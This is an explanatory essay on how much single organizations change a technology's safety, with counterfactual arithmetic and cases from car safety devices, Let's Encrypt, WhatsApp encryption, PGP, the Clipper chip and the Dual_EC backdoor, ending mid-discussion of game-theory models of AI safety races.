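# How far single organizations have changed the safety of a technology: the historical evidence

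## The question and how one organization's effect is measured

Firms, standards bodies and laboratories sometimes make a technology safer before any law requires it. A carmaker may fit a device that its competitors leave out, or a laboratory may hold back a product it could have sold. People disagree about how much such choices matter in the long run. If a company adds a safeguard that its rivals lack, and twenty years later they all have it, how much of that change did the company cause?

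(Twenty years is a realistic figure, at least for cars. The Highway Loss Data Institute's *Predicted availability of safety features on registered vehicles* (2024) notes that some crash-avoidance systems began on a small number of luxury models, and that a new feature typically takes decades to reach most vehicles on the road.)

The company could be responsible for nearly all of the change if its rivals copied it and would never have had the idea themselves. It could also be responsible for almost none, if the rivals were only eighteen months behind with their own versions and the lead brought the company little besides publicity. Twenty years later, an outsider would find these two cases hard to tell apart.

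How far one organization can change a technology's safety has become a practical question because several AI companies have made safety promises that their competitors need not match. Research that uses history to guide decisions about AI often addresses a different question. In *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, Vermeer (2024) compared whole systems of governance, those for nuclear technology, the Internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and found that none of the four technologies is a perfect analogue for AI. Measuring what one organization added to an outcome requires different terms and some arithmetic.

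### Terms

A technology's safety trajectory is how its harms and safeguards change over the years, across all its makers and users. A single organization is one firm, standards body, laboratory or team that acts by its own choice, before any law or industry agreement requires it to. A company that fits a device because a regulator told it to does not count. A structural pressure is a force that acts on every organization in a field, such as competition, liability, law, procurement or customer demand.

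The first mover is the organization that adopts a safeguard before its rivals. Diffusion is the spread of the safeguard from the first mover to the rest of the field. A mandate is a legal requirement to fit or use the safeguard.

An organization's counterfactual effect is the difference between what happened and what would have happened had it not acted. People who appraise public spending have long used this idea. The Homes and Communities Agency's *Additionality Guide* (2014), a British government handbook for housing and local growth schemes, calls this difference "additionality" and calls what would have happened anyway "deadweight". In one of its examples, an area starts with 8,000 jobs and has 20,000 ten years later, an increase of 12,000. If the area would have reached 15,000 jobs without the scheme, the scheme added only 5,000, but if it would have shrunk to 5,000, the scheme added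 15,000. A before-and-after comparison can therefore overstate or understate an effect, and an organization might have had a large effect on safety even if the safety record stayed flat.

### Four things an organization can do

An organization can make a technology safer by inventing a safeguard. It can also introduce a safeguard earlier, by fitting one that engineers already know about but nobody yet sells. It can spread the safeguard to rivals by publishing the design, licensing the patent cheaply, or taking enough customers that rivals adopt it too. And it can get the safeguard required by law, by lobbying for a mandate or by proving to a regulator that it works at a bearable price.

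Companies do one of these four things without the others more often than people usually assume. An inventor who neither uses nor licenses a patent may slow the device's spread. A firm that invented nothing may matter more than the inventor, because by selling the device in volume it left everyone else without an excuse for not adopting it. The common mistake is to show that a company did one of the four and then credit it with the rest, for example by assuming that the company that invented a device is also responsible for its widespread use.

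### What the evidence can prove

The easiest evidence to collect is the dates when the company fitted the safeguard, when each rival did, and when any mandate took effect. Dates alone can refute a claim of influence. If every rival followed within six months, and the device takes three years to develop, the rivals began work before the company fitted it, so its example did not prompt them to start.

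Dates can't establish the claim, though, because the gap between the first mover and its followers can be shorter or longer than the delay the first mover prevented. Suppose rivals followed the company after five years. If they copied it, they would have taken even longer without it, so five years understates its effect. If they were already developing their own versions, and slowed down because the company held the patent or because its device sold badly, five years overstates its effect.

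Independent invention bears on the narrower question of whether an idea depended on one inventor. In *How common is independent discovery?*, Clancy reviews attempts to count how often two groups reach the same result at about the same time, and puts the figure at roughly 2 to 3 percent of academic papers. If that is also the yearly chance that somebody else publishes an idea its author has dropped, an ordinary idea would probably still be unpublished after twenty years, with a chance of 0.98 or 0.97 to the twentieth power, or between 54 and 67 percent. Important ideas attract more people. If the yearly chance is 10 percent, a figure Clancy uses for illustration, the chance that the idea is still unpublished after twenty years falls to 12 percent.

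Brian Potter's essay *How Common Is Multiple Invention?* covers about 190 historic inventions from 1800 to 1970 and reports a much higher rate. Of these, 105 involved some kind of parallel effort, and in 72 cases more than one inventor succeeded or nearly did. The two results are compatible because Potter's list contains only famous inventions. This is selection bias, in which the cases studied are not typical of all cases, and it can affect safety history too. A rival would therefore have been fairly likely to invent a device against a danger that everyone could see. This is less likely for an idea whose importance became clear only afterwards, and Clancy sees the real fragility in such ideas. Potter's sample includes some inventions of that sort and still has a high rate of duplication, but he treats this as weak evidence.

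It is also hard to verify that inventors worked independently. Charles Goodyear and Thomas Hancock both developed processes for vulcanizing rubber, but Hancock apparently began after taking apart a sample of Goodyear's. Even independent invention doesn't prove that another firm would have sold the product, because several people can invent the same design and have it go unused for thirty years until one firm decides to pay for it.

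Comparing adopters of a safeguard with non-adopters can show whether it works, and how well, but people who buy safer cars may already be more careful drivers. *Lives Saved by Vehicle Safety Technologies* (Kahane 2015), a study for the American road-safety regulator, draws on evaluations that reduce this problem by comparing vehicles of the same model built just before and just after the model received a device. The raw trend in deaths would greatly overstate the effect of vehicle technology. Deaths of car and light-truck occupants per mile fell by 81 percent in the United States between 1960 and 2012. Kahane estimates that vehicle technology, including the greater use of seat belts, cut the risk by 56 percent, and that everything else (roads, medicine, fewer young drivers and so on) cut it by 57 percent. Together, these reductions left the risk at about 19 percent of its 1960 level (0.44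 × 0.43).

Such a study measures the effect of the device compared with no device. Kahane's total of 613,501 lives saved from 1960 to 2012 is a number of this kind. The number is sound, but it can't be credited to whichever firm came first, because another firm might have fitted the same device the following year.

Even the credit given to each safety device depends on a convention, the order in which the devices are counted. Kahane imagines 1,000 drivers who die in frontal crashes in cars built to the standard of 1960. Energy-absorbing steering columns would have saved 121 of them, three-point belts another 369, and airbags another 129, for a total of 619. Here each device gets credit only for people the older devices had failed to save. If the airbag is counted first, at the same effectiveness of 25.3 percent, it gets credit for 253 lives, and the total is still 619. Likewise, if a company's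 example and a regulator's rule would each have achieved part of an improvement alone, the company's credit depends on which is counted first.

Internal records, such as minutes, memos and testimony, bear directly on why somebody made a decision. Political scientists call the systematic use of such material process tracing. Collier, in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts the evidence into four tests, according to what passing or failing does to a hypothesis. Take the hypothesis that a rival fitted the safeguard because the company had done so:

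- A straw-in-the-wind test shifts the odds slightly. A trade magazine praised the company's device in the year the rival decided.
- A hoop test can eliminate the hypothesis but can't confirm it. The rival's managers must at least have known about the device before they decided.
- A smoking-gun test can confirm the hypothesis, while failing it does only moderate damage. A memo urges the rival's board to fit the device because the company is taking its customers.
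- A doubly decisive test confirms one explanation and eliminates the others. Collier cautions that social scientists seldom manage a definitive elimination.

An article in *Qualitative & Multi-Method Research* (2014) points out that evidence from inside a case guards against errors that arise from comparing cases alone. But people write memos for readers, and the stated reason may be one chosen to please the board. More fundamentally, even an honest memo concerns one decision on one date. It can prove that the company's example led the rival to act that year, but not that a lawsuit wouldn't have done so two years later.

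### The measure

The later cases need a common yardstick, and a crude one will do:

effect = harm avoided per year × years by which the safeguard came earlier × share of users it reached

The harm avoided per year is the harm the safeguard would prevent each year if every user had it. The years are the time between when users got the safeguard and when the same users would have got it without the organization. The share counts only people who had the safeguard during those years because of the organization and who used it, so someone who left a seat belt unbuckled does not count.

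For example, suppose a safeguard would prevent 1,000 deaths a year if every car had it. One company, whose customers make up a tenth of all drivers, fits it five years before anyone else would have, and after that everything happens as it would have anyway. The company's effect is 1,000 × 5 × 0.1, or 500 deaths avoided. If half of all drivers, on average, had the safeguard over twenty years, it prevented 10,000 deaths. Crediting the company with all of them would overstate its effect by a factor of twenty.

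Small changes to the story move the result a long way:

| What the company's choice changed | Harm avoided per year at full use | Years earlier | Share of users | Deaths avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rivals were only a year behind | 1,000 | 1 | 10% | 100 |
| Rivals were five years behind and took no notice | 1,000 | 5 | 10% | 500 |
| Rivals followed its example, so every user got the safeguard five years sooner | 1,000 | 5 | 100% | 5,000 |

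The last row matters most. A company's effect is proportional to its market share if it protects only its own customers, but to the whole market if it speeds up the entire field through imitation or a mandate. The effect can also be negative. If the company's patent delays the other 90 percent of drivers by two years, 1,000 × 2 × 0.9, or 1,800, lives are lost, compared with the 500 it saved among its own customers.

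This measure is related to a more general one in *The Significance, Persistence, Contingency Framework* (MacAskill, Thomas and Vallinder, 2022), which splits the value that an event adds through some feature of the world into three factors. Significance is the added value divided by the added time (ΔV/ΔT), persistence is how long the feature lasts (T), and contingency is the fraction of that time due to the event (ΔT/T). Their product is the added value, ΔV. In the example with 500 deaths avoided, the safeguard is present for twenty years and would have been present for fifteen of them regardless. Significance is then 100 deaths avoided per extra year, persistence is 20 years, and contingency is 5/20, so the product is again 500.

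The number of years is by far the least certain of the three inputs. Crash data can provide the harm avoided, and sales or registration figures can provide the share, but no record shows when a rival would have acted if the company hadn't. Estimates should therefore use several possible dates. The inputs should be multiplied for each case before the results are averaged because, as MacAskill and colleagues note, the expectation of a product is not usually the product of the expectations. Suppose the company is equally likely to have gained one year for 10 percent of users or nine years for 50 percent. The outcomes are 100 and 4,500 deaths avoided, which average 2,300. Averaging the years and the shares first would give 1,000 × 5 × 0.3, or 1,500.

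### Three views

People who accept this arithmetic can still disagree about what numbers to expect. One view is that a single organization can redirect a technology by making a choice that others build on and that nobody else was about to make. A second is that incentives from competition, liability, law and customers determine how safe a technology becomes. On this view, organizations face a collective action problem, in which all would gain if all acted but each loses by acting alone, so a lone first mover either gives up or does what would have happened anyway. A third view is that organizations matter when rule-makers follow them, so a first mover's lasting contribution is the mandate or common standard that its example makes possible.

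## The view that one organization can redirect a technology: everyday encryption

People who think that one organization can redirect a technology argue that a small group can change a whole field if others may copy its safeguard for free, the safeguard is on by default, and it is built into something many others depend on. Volvo made a safeguard free to copy when it opened its seat-belt patent to other carmakers. AI companies that hope to set off a "race to the top" in safety rely on a related argument.

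Encryption on the web and in messaging apps is probably the best case for this view. In 2015 most web pages were still sent unencrypted, so strangers could read them in transit. By 2020 most were encrypted, and more than a billion people had messages that even the messaging company couldn't read. Two very small organizations had done much of the work.

### What the encryption protects

A browser that loads a page over HTTP, the web's original protocol, does so without encryption. Whoever runs a network along the way, such as a café, an internet provider or a government, can read the page and alter it. HTTPS encrypts this traffic. *Measuring HTTPS Adoption on the Web* (Felt, Barnes and colleagues, 2017) lists three protections it gives: outsiders can't read the content, they can't change it, and the browser can check that it has reached the site it asked for. An observer may still see the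 site's name and how much data passes. Many fraudulent sites also use HTTPS, so it doesn't show that a site is trustworthy.

HTTPS protects a message only as far as the messaging company's server, where the company can read it. With end-to-end encryption, the sender's device encrypts the message and only the recipient's device has the key, so the company relays text it can't read, although it can still see who writes to whom and when.

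### How Let's Encrypt gave certificates away

To offer HTTPS, a site needs a certificate, a file in which a certificate authority vouches that a particular encryption key belongs to that site. Browsers accept certificates only from authorities they trust. *Let's Encrypt* (Aas, Barnes and colleagues, 2019) reports that in 2015 the five largest authorities that sold certificates charged an average of $178 to cover one site for one year. The site's owner had to generate a key, file a request, prove control of the site, wait (sometimes for days) and then configure the server with obscure commands, which often took more than an hour. The owner had to repeat all this every year or so. A 2013 study found that only 45 percent of certificates on HTTPS servers were correctly configured, and owners let about a fifth of trusted certificates lapse.

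In 2012 two groups set out separately to automate all this, one at the University of Michigan and the Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights charity, and the other at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser. They learned of each other, joined forces in May 2013 and founded a nonprofit, the Internet Security Research Group (ISRG). Its certificate authority, Let's Encrypt, opened to the public in December 2015. A typical request works as follows:

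1. A program on the site's server creates a pair of keys and registers the public one with Let's Encrypt as its account.
2. The program orders a certificate for a name such as example.com.
3. Let's Encrypt replies with a random string and a list of ways to prove control of the name.
4. The program publishes the string at an agreed address on the site.
5. Let's Encrypt fetches that address. If the string is there, whoever placed the order controls the site.
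6. The program sends a formal signing request, and Let's Encrypt issues the certificate.

Nobody at either end needs to do anything by hand. The certificates last only 90 days, which gives owners a strong reason to let the program renew them, since few people will do it by hand every quarter. Aas and colleagues argue that making certificates free and making them automatic depended on each other. An authority that gives away millions of certificates can't pay staff to check them, and a hosting company could hardly fetch certificates for all its customers if it had to pay for each one.

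Browsers also had to trust the new authority, and a newly accepted authority can take years to work on most Android phones. ISRG looked into buying an established authority's root, the master key behind its certificates, at an estimated price of $1 million to $8 million. It instead arranged for IdenTrust, an authority that browsers already trusted, to countersign its certificates, so they worked in nearly every browser from the start. Aas and colleagues contrast Let's Encrypt, which needed changes only to servers, with DANE, a standard published in 2012 that also offered free authentication of servers but needed changes to browsers as well. Browser makers had no reason to support DANE while no servers used it, and servers couldn't use it until browsers supported it.

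Let's Encrypt stayed small. It reported having four engineers and $1 million in 2015, and 12 engineers and $4.5 million in 2025, when it served 500 million domains (Let's Encrypt, 2025). By the end of that year it served 762 million websites, according to its director's annual letter, *A Note from our Executive Director* (Aas, 2025).

Use of HTTPS rose quickly over the same period. Chrome users loaded 30 to 45 percent of pages over HTTPS in 2015 and 72 to 95 percent in 2019, depending on the platform. *HTTPS by default* (2025), by Thompson, Acer and colleagues, who work on Chrome's security, puts the share at 95 to 99 percent around 2020, after which it levelled off. Let's Encrypt's worldwide figures are lower. ISRG (2019) reported a rise from 39 percent to over 80 percent in four years. A later retrospective by Aas, quoted in *10 Years of Let's Encrypt Certificates*, says the share rose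 from below 30 percent to around 80 percent in the first five years and then stayed there. The sources disagree about the level, but all show the share at least roughly doubling within about five years.

### How much of the rise Let's Encrypt caused

In the letter, Aas writes of the rise, "We can't claim all the credit for that", but does claim a leading role. Whether that claim is right depends a good deal on what one counts.

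Let's Encrypt supplied certificates to most sites that used HTTPS, but these protected only a small share of traffic. In January 2019 it had issued more valid certificates than all other authorities together, and 58 percent of the site names that answered over HTTPS used one. Yet its certificates protected only 3.6 percent of the secure connections made by users of Firefox's test version, because the busiest sites bought theirs elsewhere. The share of Chrome page loads that were encrypted had meanwhile risen by 40 to 50 percentage points. Connections and page loads are different units, but the gap between these figures is too wide for that to explain, so most of the extra encryption in people's daily browsing relied on certificates from other authorities.

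Some of the smaller sites also got their certificates from other authorities. Aas and colleagues followed 141,000 domains that stayed among the million most popular from 2015 to 2019. The number without HTTPS fell by 41,780, from 62,142 to 20,362. At the end of the period, 30,229 of the domains used Let's Encrypt certificates. Even if all of those sites had been new to HTTPS, at least 11,551 of the sites that adopted it, more than a quarter, used another authority. The true figure is probably higher, since many of the popular sites that use Let's Encrypt already had HTTPS and switched from another authority.

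Felt and colleagues divide the credit in a similar way. Among 100 leading sites outside Google, the share that used HTTPS by default rose from 24 to 44 percent in the year to February 2017. They attribute this rise to public demand and to new browser features that worked only over HTTPS. Across a list of roughly a million sites, the share that offered HTTPS at all rose from 30 to 40 percent in ten months, which they attribute to Let's Encrypt and publishing platforms such as Squarespace. These explanations are informed judgement more than measurement, and Richard Barnes, who co-wrote the paper, had helped to build Let's Encrypt.

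*HTTPS Adoption in the Longtail* (Mirian, Thompson and colleagues, 2018) provides a better test of whether price and defaults mattered, based on a scan of a million sites in August 2017. HTTPS worked on 60 percent of the top 10,000 sites and 45 percent of the rest. A site's age and server software barely predicted whether it had HTTPS, but its hosting company was a much better predictor. Cloudflare, a network that sits between websites and their visitors, switched HTTPS on for its customers automatically and for free, and 81 percent of the smaller sites that used it had HTTPS. At GoDaddy, which left HTTPS out of its cheapest website builder and charged for it on other plans, the figure was 24 percent. Let's Encrypt's share of certificates was four times as high among the smaller sites as among the top ones, as one would expect if cost had been holding the smaller sites back.

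These are correlations, and they don't hold for every host. OVH, a French host, also switched HTTPS on automatically, but only 49 percent of its smaller sites had it, compared with 51 percent at Digital Ocean, where customers had to set it up themselves. Digital Ocean's customers may have been better at doing so.

Cloudflare began giving all its customers free, automatic certificates in September 2014, more than a year before Let's Encrypt opened. Cloudflare's program and the two groups that started independently in 2012 make it hard to argue that the idea depended on one team. If the Michigan group had never met, the Mozilla group would probably have built something similar.

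A free certificate authority open to every host was harder to replace. Cloudflare's certificates helped only its own customers, while Let's Encrypt let any Cloudflare competitor or hobbyist offer the same thing, and about 200 hosting companies built it in. Price (2016), in *EFF*, quotes the charity's review of that year, which attributed a sizeable part of the growth to large hosts that made HTTPS a default, including WordPress.com, Shopify and OVH. A few dozen decisions by such companies moved millions of sites to HTTPS without any action by the sites' owners. This is what people who hold the view mean by a point on which many others depend.

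#### Rival causes

In June 2013 Edward Snowden, a contractor for the US National Security Agency, began to reveal how much internet traffic the agency collected. Many people date the spread of encryption from that month. The revelations can't have prompted Let's Encrypt, because its two founding groups were already at work in 2012 and had merged by May 2013. They may well have made fundraising easier, as the first sponsors committed money in late 2014. They probably had a larger effect on the big sites. Felt and colleagues write that many large websites moved to HTTPS in response to news of surveillance and tampering, and those sites carry most of the traffic.

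The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which writes the internet's technical standards, formally declared in May 2014 that mass surveillance is an attack that protocol designers should work to counter. This gave engineers a reason to build encryption into new designs. But it put no pressure on owners of existing websites, so it is a weak explanation for the rise in encryption between 2015 and 2019. The IETF contributed more directly by adopting Let's Encrypt's method of issuing certificates as a standard that any other certificate authority could use.

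Google encouraged HTTPS through its search engine and, more strongly, through warnings in Chrome. The search engine began to favour HTTPS sites in 2014, but only as "a very lightweight signal". In early 2017 Chrome began to mark HTTP pages as "not secure" if they asked for passwords or card numbers, and in July 2018 it put the label on every HTTP page. In Firefox, the two-week average share of page loads over HTTPS first passed 50 percent in about January 2017, as Threatpost reported at the time, so the labels could have contributed little to the first half of the shift to HTTPS, though they may account for a good part of the second half.

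The effect of Chrome's warning labels is hard to separate from that of Let's Encrypt's free certificates. A browser can't usefully warn people about most of the web, and it is a little unfair to label a hobbyist's site insecure because the hobbyist didn't spend $178 on a certificate. Thompson and colleagues say that high adoption makes stronger measures possible. Let's Encrypt may therefore have cleared the way for Chrome's warnings, which then sent more sites to Let's Encrypt. As with the airbags and seat belts in Kahane's calculation, the credit each gets depends on which is counted first.

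Multiplying harm by years and share shows how much this matters. Suppose Let's Encrypt brought HTTPS forward by two years for the 3.6 percent of connections that used its certificates. The effect is 0.036 × 2, or about 0.07 of the harm that a wholly unencrypted web would do in a year. Suppose it also made the browser warnings feasible, bringing HTTPS forward by three years for another 20 percent of connections. That adds 0.2 × 3, or 0.6, more than eight times as much. The years and the 20 percent are invented, but any plausible numbers would lead to the same conclusion. If Let's Encrypt had a large effect, most of it came through what other organizations could do once certificates were free.

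Chrome may be the clearer example of one organization setting terms for a field. In October 2026, *Chrome Now Warns Before Insecure HTTP Connections* (DeBlasio, Trouton and colleagues, 2026) announced that the browser now asks all users for permission, by default, before it makes an insecure connection. Six weeks later, Google gave certificate authorities until 15 March 2027 to stop relying on one type of key (*Keeping HTTPS Connections Safe in Chrome*, 2026). After that date, Chrome users will see a full-page warning when they visit a site whose certificate depends on such a key. No legislature voted on either change, but Google can do this because so many people use Chrome. A small nonprofit could not have done it by giving something away.

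HTTPS use also varied widely between countries with the same browser and the same free certificates. In February 2017 Chrome users on Windows loaded 63 percent of pages over HTTPS in the United States, 36 percent in Japan and 29 percent in South Korea. Felt and colleagues could only guess at the reasons, which might be cultural, technical or legal. Free certificates had not closed these gaps after about a year.

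### The Signal protocol and WhatsApp

The Signal protocol, a method of end-to-end encryption, reached most of its users through one company, WhatsApp, whereas Let's Encrypt reached users through hundreds of hosting companies. Open Whisper Systems, a small group led by the programmer Moxie Marlinspike, developed the protocol for its own messaging app and published the code. WhatsApp began to build it in during 2014. On 5 April 2016, WhatsApp announced that every message and call between people with the current version of its app was now end-to-end encrypted, on every kind of phone. It had about a billion users at the time. The encryption was on by default, and users couldn't turn it off.

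The protocol had to work for people who know nothing about keys and whose phones are often offline. Each phone creates its own keys and leaves the public halves on WhatsApp's server, including a stock of single-use keys. When Alice first writes to Bob, her phone fetches a set of his public keys and combines them with her own private keys to compute a shared secret. Bob's phone can compute the same secret when it comes back online, but the server can't, because it never has a private key. The two phones then change the encryption key with every message. A thief who steals the current key can't decrypt earlier messages, and soon can't decrypt new ones either, because the phones mix in fresh secrets as replies go back and forth.

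Whoever controlled the server could still give Alice a false key for Bob. The two of them can guard against this by comparing a code, but few people do. The encryption also did not cover copies of chats that users backed up to Apple's or Google's servers, until WhatsApp offered encrypted backups as an option in 2021.

WhatsApp might have adopted end-to-end encryption without Open Whisper Systems. Apple had encrypted iMessage end to end by default since 2011, using its own design, so neither the idea nor the default was new. WhatsApp, which Facebook owned from 2014, could presumably have paid for its own protocol. Open Whisper Systems probably saved it some time and some mistakes. That matters a good deal for a service of that size, but it is a smaller effect than causing a billion people to have encryption.

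WhatsApp's own decision looks harder to replace, and the best evidence is how its owner, Facebook, handled its other large messaging service, Messenger. Facebook added the Signal protocol to Messenger in 2016, but only as an option that users had to choose for each conversation, and it didn't begin to make end-to-end encryption the default until December 2023. Although the two services shared an owner, a free protocol and a public that had read about Snowden, Messenger's users waited more than seven years longer. If industry-wide pressure had been forcing every service to encrypt by default, the delay should have been much shorter. Seven years overstates what WhatsApp's users gained, because Messenger was harder to convert. People used it on several devices at once, and governments lobbied against the change. But even two years of earlier encryption for a billion people would be a very large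 effect for one company's decision.

### Why PGP stayed small

PGP, short for Pretty Good Privacy, shows that making encryption free does not guarantee wide use. Phil Zimmermann, an American programmer, released it in 1991. It was free and could protect anybody's email with strong encryption, but very few people ever used it.

Someone who wanted to use PGP had to install it separately, create a pair of keys, find the correspondent's public key and check that the key was genuine. The correspondent had to have done the same. PGP was therefore useless to its first adopter and of little use to other early adopters, a problem that later stopped DANE. It was also difficult to use. In 1999 the researchers Alma Whitten and Doug Tygar gave twelve people 90 minutes to send signed and encrypted email using a version with a graphical interface. Only a third of them succeeded, and three sent the secret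 message unencrypted by mistake.

American prosecutors investigated Zimmermann for three years over the export of PGP, which may also have discouraged email companies from building it in. But PGP remained a tool for specialists even after they dropped the case in 1996 and the government relaxed its export rules soon afterwards. WhatsApp's users did none of the work that PGP required, because the company had done it for them.

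### When governments push back

Governments can also decide what one organization can spread. Vermeer traces American attempts to control encryption from the 1970s, when the NSA tried to get the National Science Foundation to stop funding research into it. For about two decades the government treated encryption products as munitions. Companies could not sell products abroad with encryption above a certain strength unless the products allowed for key escrow, in which a copy of the key is kept for authorized requests. Determined users got strong encryption anyway, but the rules slowed its spread at home as well as abroad. The rules also led engineers to write weak, "export-grade" options into standards, which left security holes long after the rules had gone. Court cases, legislation and a critical report from the National Academies in 1996 helped end most of the restrictions within a few years.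 Let's Encrypt and WhatsApp came after that, and neither could have offered its encryption worldwide in 1990.

#### The Clipper chip

In April 1993 the White House proposed that manufacturers build the Clipper chip, a strong encryption chip designed by the NSA, into telephones. Each chip would have its own key, split between two government agencies, and investigators with legal authority could combine the halves to decrypt calls. The scheme was voluntary, but the government hoped that its own purchases would make Clipper the standard. In 1994 Matt Blaze, a researcher at AT&T, showed that users could forge the data that identified the chip to investigators, which let them encrypt calls without giving the government access. Few people outside government wanted the phones anyway, and the plan had failed by 1996. The government was the country's most powerful customer, but it could not make Clipper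 the default because buyers could choose something else.

#### Dual_EC

The NSA had more success with a component that few people examined. Encryption depends on random numbers, because anyone who can predict the numbers can work out the keys. In 2006 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published a standard that included Dual_EC, a random number generator that the NSA had promoted. The generator keeps a secret number *s* and uses two fixed points on a mathematical curve, *P* and *Q*. In each round it outputs most of *sQ* and computes *sP* to get its next secret number.

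The weakness lies in where the two points came from. If somebody chose them so that *P* = *eQ*, and kept the number *e*, then that person can take an output, multiply it by *e*, and get

*e* × *sQ* = *s* × *eQ* = *sP*

which gives the next secret and with it every later output. The generator holds back a few bits of each result, but a computer can try all the possibilities quickly. Two Microsoft researchers, Dan Shumow and Niels Ferguson, pointed this out in 2007. They did not know whether anybody had kept such a number. In September 2013 newspapers reported, from Snowden's documents, that the NSA had worked to put a weakness into the standard. NIST then advised against using the generator and later withdrew it.

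Dual_EC was much slower than its alternatives, so engineers had little reason to choose it. It spread because it was in the standard and because RSA, a large security company, had made it the default in a toolkit that other firms built into their products. Reuters reported in December 2013 that the NSA had paid RSA $10 million under a contract that set this default. RSA denied that it had knowingly weakened its products. In 2015 Juniper, which makes network equipment, found unauthorized code in its firewalls, and researchers showed that an intruder had replaced the point *Q*, apparently to read the traffic.

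This case supports the view that one organization can redirect a technology. The NSA made users less safe in the same way that Let's Encrypt made them safer, through a free component that was on by default and that other people's products depended on. Whoever controls such a default can do either, and most users can't tell whether a change has made them more or less safe.

#### Britain and Apple's backups

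Apple has offered an optional setting called Advanced Data Protection since December 2022. It extends end-to-end encryption to most of what a customer stores on Apple's servers, including phone backups, so Apple can't hand over the contents. In January 2025 the British government used the Investigatory Powers Act 2016 to secretly order Apple to provide access to such data. The press revealed the order in February. Later that month Apple stopped offering the setting to new users in Britain and said existing users there would have to switch it off. It also challenged the order before the Investigatory Powers Tribunal, the court that hears complaints about surveillance.

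The law forbids a company to disclose such an order, so the public has learned about the dispute from leaks, tribunal rulings and American officials. In August 2025 Tulsi Gabbard, then the American director of national intelligence, announced that Britain had agreed to drop its demand. The demand had alarmed American officials because it could apply to American users. In October 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Britain had issued a second order in September, limited to the data of British users.

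When Apple withdrew the setting, iMessage and FaceTime stayed end-to-end encrypted by default in Britain. British customers lost a protection that they would have had to find in a menu and turn on. A government can remove an opt-in safeguard more easily than one that a billion people already use automatically, because far fewer people notice the loss.

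## The view that incentives decide: chemical plants and nuclear operators

Encryption may be an unusually easy case because it cost the websites and messaging companies that adopted it fairly little. Most safeguards cost money, and a firm that pays for one alone has higher costs than its rivals. It can raise its prices and lose customers, or keep them down and give its investors a lower return than they could get elsewhere. People who think incentives decide how safe a technology becomes expect such a firm to drop the safeguard, or to shrink until its choice hardly matters. If the safeguard survives, they say, customers, insurers or courts had already made it worth having, and a rival would soon have adopted it anyway. They can cite Ford's safety campaign of 1956 and Anthropic's decision in February 2026 to drop its unilateral commitments to pause.

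### Momentum and lock-in

Thomas Hughes, a historian of electric power systems, described how technologies acquire momentum. A young system is fairly easy to steer. As it grows, it gathers factories, suppliers, trained workers, rules and people whose careers depend on it, all of which push it further in the direction it is already going. Hughes thought a mature system could still change direction. American carmakers moved to smaller and cleaner cars after 1970, but this took more pressure than any single carmaker could have applied: an oil embargo, competition from imports, environmental campaigns and new laws, all within a few years.

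The economist W. Brian Arthur showed in 1989 how a market can lock in one design. Suppose half the buyers prefer design A and half prefer B, the preference is worth 10 points to each buyer, and a design gains 0.1 points for every person who already owns it. Once B has over 100 more owners than A, even buyers who prefer A choose B, and A never recovers. Buyers arrive in random order, so which design gets that far ahead depends on luck, and the winner may be the worse design. A safer design introduced later has to make up for B's whole lead, which keeps growing.

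Both ideas allow a single organization considerable influence early on. In Arthur's model, a company that put a hundred or so extra copies of the safer design into use at the start could determine which design won. The claim that incentives decide is therefore most plausible for mature industries.

### A game between two firms

Two firms sell the same product, and each would earn 12 (in millions, say) if nothing went wrong. A safeguard costs a firm 4. A firm that leaves it out has accidents, which scare customers away from the product in general and so cost both firms 3 each. The first number in each cell is the firm's profit and the second is its rival's:

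| | Rival fits the safeguard | Rival leaves it out |
|---|---|---|
| Firm fits the safeguard | 8, 8 | 5, 9 |
| Firm leaves it out | 9, 5 | 6, 6 |

Fitting the safeguard costs a firm 4 and saves it 3, so the firm loses 1 whatever its rival does. So both firms leave it out and earn 6 each, though each would earn 8 if both fitted it. This is a collective action problem, and with these accident losses it arises whenever the safeguard costs between 3 and 6. If it cost less than 3, each firm would fit it without being pushed. If it cost more than 6, the firms would be better off without it even if they could agree to fit it, though their customers might not be.

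Fairly small changes reverse the result:

| What changes | Firm's gain from fitting the safeguard, whatever its rival does |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 3 − 4 = −1 |
| Customers take business worth 2 from a firm without it to a firm with it | 3 + 2 − 4 = +1 |
| A firm without it pays a penalty of 2 | 3 + 2 − 4 = +1 |
| The safeguard's cost falls from 4 to 2 | 3 − 2 = +1 |

The average penalty has to be more than 1 to change the result. A fine of 20 is enough if the authorities catch one offender in ten, but not if they catch one in forty, since the average penalty is then 0.5.

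When customers care, a firm that is alone in fitting the safeguard earns 7 and cuts its rival's profit to 7, and the rival can get back to 8 by copying it. The rival could have noticed the same customers without help, so its copying doesn't show that the first firm led it to change. The last row is harder to reconcile with the view that incentives decide, because an outside organization can lower the cost for everybody, as Let's Encrypt did with certificates, and so change the incentives without any law.

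### Races and promises

Competition can put more pressure on safety in a race, where the first to finish takes most of the reward. Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman modelled such a race for AI in *Racing to the Precipice* (2013). Each team has a capability and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so its score is its capability minus its level of safety, and the highest score wins. The winner avoids disaster with a probability equal to its level of safety. A team values its own safe win at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's safe win at 1 − *e*, where *e* measures how much it minds losing.

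Suppose the teams know each other's capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ and chooses safety *s*. The runner-up can overtake by choosing a safety just under *s* − Δ, which is also what it can then expect to gain. If it stays behind, it expects *s*(1 − *e*). It will stay behind only if

*s*(1 − *e*) ≥ *s* − Δ, which means *s* ≤ Δ/*e*

If the leader is ahead by 0.2 and its rival thinks losing is as bad as a disaster (*e* = 1), the leader can choose a safety level of at most 0.2 and still win, which leaves an 80 percent chance of disaster. If it chooses 0.5, it loses to a rival that chooses just under 0.3. If the rival minds losing less (*e* = 0.4), the leader can choose 0.5 and still win. Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman also found that extra teams generally made the race more dangerous and, less obviously, that it became more dangerous when teams knew more about each other's capabilities.

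*Voluntary safety commitments provide an escape from over-regulation in AI development* (Han, Lenaerts and colleagues, 2021) models the effect of sanctions in this sort of race. Teams from a population of 100 meet in pairs and tend to copy whatever strategy earns more. A safe team gives up some of its payoff in every round and moves at speed 1. An unsafe team gives up nothing and moves at a higher speed, *s*, but may lose everything in a disaster.

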